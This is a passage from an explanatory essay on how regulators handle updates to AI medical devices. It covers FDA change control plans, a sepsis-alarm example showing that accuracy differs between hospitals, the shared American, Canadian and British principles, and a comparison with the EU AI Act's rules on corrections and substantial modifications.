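If the health chatbot were a medical device, a plan could cover corrections to its painkiller doses, which the company could test against a list drawn up by pharmacists. The contraception rule would fit much less well, because the FDA expects changes in a plan to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, and no test could settle whether the rule does.

Carvalho found that only 15 of the 1,016 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024 had a plan, or about 1.5%. Another 38 devices with plans did not use AI. The share is low partly because many of the devices are older than the 2022 law, and the FDA finished its guidance on plans for AI devices only in December 2024. The share is therefore a poor guide to how often manufacturers use plans now.

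### Updates that differ between hospitals

The same device, unchanged, can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Suppose an AI tool warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It catches 90% of cases and gives no warning for 90% of patients without sepsis. Each hospital uses it to check 1,000 patients.

| | City emergency department | Small rural hospital |
|---|---|---|
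| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 20 |
| Cases caught | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 16% |

Nurses in the rural hospital might start to ignore the alarms, since five out of six are false. A local update could make the tool raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more cases. The best setting depends on how the hospital weighs a missed case against wasted attention, so even a technical adjustment can involve a judgement that the hospital's staff should make. The example also assumes that the tool is equally accurate in both places, which may not be true if the rural hospital's patients or records differ from those in the training data.

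FDA officials wrote in a medical journal in 2024 that AI's performance "should be monitored in the environment in which it is being used". Paulsen (2024), in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, quotes this and describes the Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI device that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. When the FDA authorised it, it required devices of this type to have a plan for managing their performance after they go on sale.

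Local updates need more checking than global ones. When 100 hospitals use the same version, the manufacturer can combine all their results. If each hospital has its own version, a good result in Boston is weaker evidence about the version in rural Ohio, and a small hospital may have too few cases to test its version properly. Hospitals that train a shared model face a similar trade-off when they adapt it to their own patients.

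The FDA therefore encourages manufacturers to discuss local updates with it early, and gives the same advice about updates the software makes by itself. Paulsen lists what the FDA would probably consider for a device that keeps learning, including limits on how much automatic updates can change the device and monitoring across many sites that allows for local adaptations.

Hospitals get information about these updates but no veto. The FDA recommends that the device's label describe each change, how well the device now performs and how users will hear about updates, for example through a version history. This information would help the rural hospital notice that its tool had changed, but the hospital could keep the old version only if its contract allowed.

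### Why American approval stops at the border

When the FDA authorises a plan, the plan becomes part of the device's American marketing authorisation. The manufacturer doesn't have to apply to the FDA again, but it still needs any permission that another country requires. The faster imaging system could reach hospitals in Ohio while a hospital in Toronto waited for the Canadian regulator.

If each country decides for itself whether to accept a correction, patients abroad could also wait for a dangerous error to be fixed. But a foreign regulator can then check whether the results of tests on American patients apply to its own patients. It might reasonably accept a correction to a clear calculation error quickly and take longer over a retrained model.

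In October 2023 the American, Canadian and British regulators published five shared principles for these plans in the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023). A plan should be limited to specific changes within the device's intended use, manage risk, be based on evidence, be transparent to users and cover the device's whole life. Under the first principle, a plan can include ways to detect an update that fails its performance tests and then stop or reverse it, which is especially useful for behaviour fixes.

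The principles encourage countries to bring their rules closer together but allow for plans to work differently in each country. They do not oblige Canada or Britain to accept a plan because the FDA has. They are useful because a manufacturer can write one well-organised plan and adapt it for the three regulators, who at least agree on what it should contain.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. If a company describes a future change in its first assessment under the Act, making that change later does not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. Carvalho argues that the Act is too vague about which other changes count as substantial, and gives manufacturers much less guidance than the FDA does. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on this. Without clear guidelines, a European manufacturer may delay a useful correction because it cannot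 tell whether it would need a new assessment.

### Restricting by default or approving in advance

The European procedure and the American plans make opposite assumptions about what should happen when other authorities do nothing.

| | AI Act, Articles 79 to 81 | American change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| What spreads | A correction or restriction that one country ordered | Updates that the manufacturer chose |
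| When the authority checks | After it suspects a problem | Before the manufacturer makes the change |
| If the other authorities or the regulator do nothing | One country's restriction extends to the whole EU | The manufacturer has no authorised plan |
| Who can refuse | Another EU country's authority or the Commission, if the company has resisted | The FDA, before it authorises the plan |
| Where it applies | The EU | The United States |

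Spreading a restriction by default makes sense when a mistaken restriction does less harm than a dangerous system left in use. That is usually true of an essay-marking program, because teachers can mark essays themselves for six months. This is less clear for a sepsis alarm that hospitals rely on. If one country's authority bans the alarm because it misses cases in one language, extending the ban everywhere else could lead to deaths.

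Approval in advance avoids that problem, but only for changes that somebody has foreseen. OpenAI could not have written a plan for the goblins in its models, because nobody expected them. A plan can prepare for an unforeseen failure only in a general way, by including a tested method for returning to an earlier version. With such a method, a company in Europe could also withdraw a faulty update well within the 15 working days.
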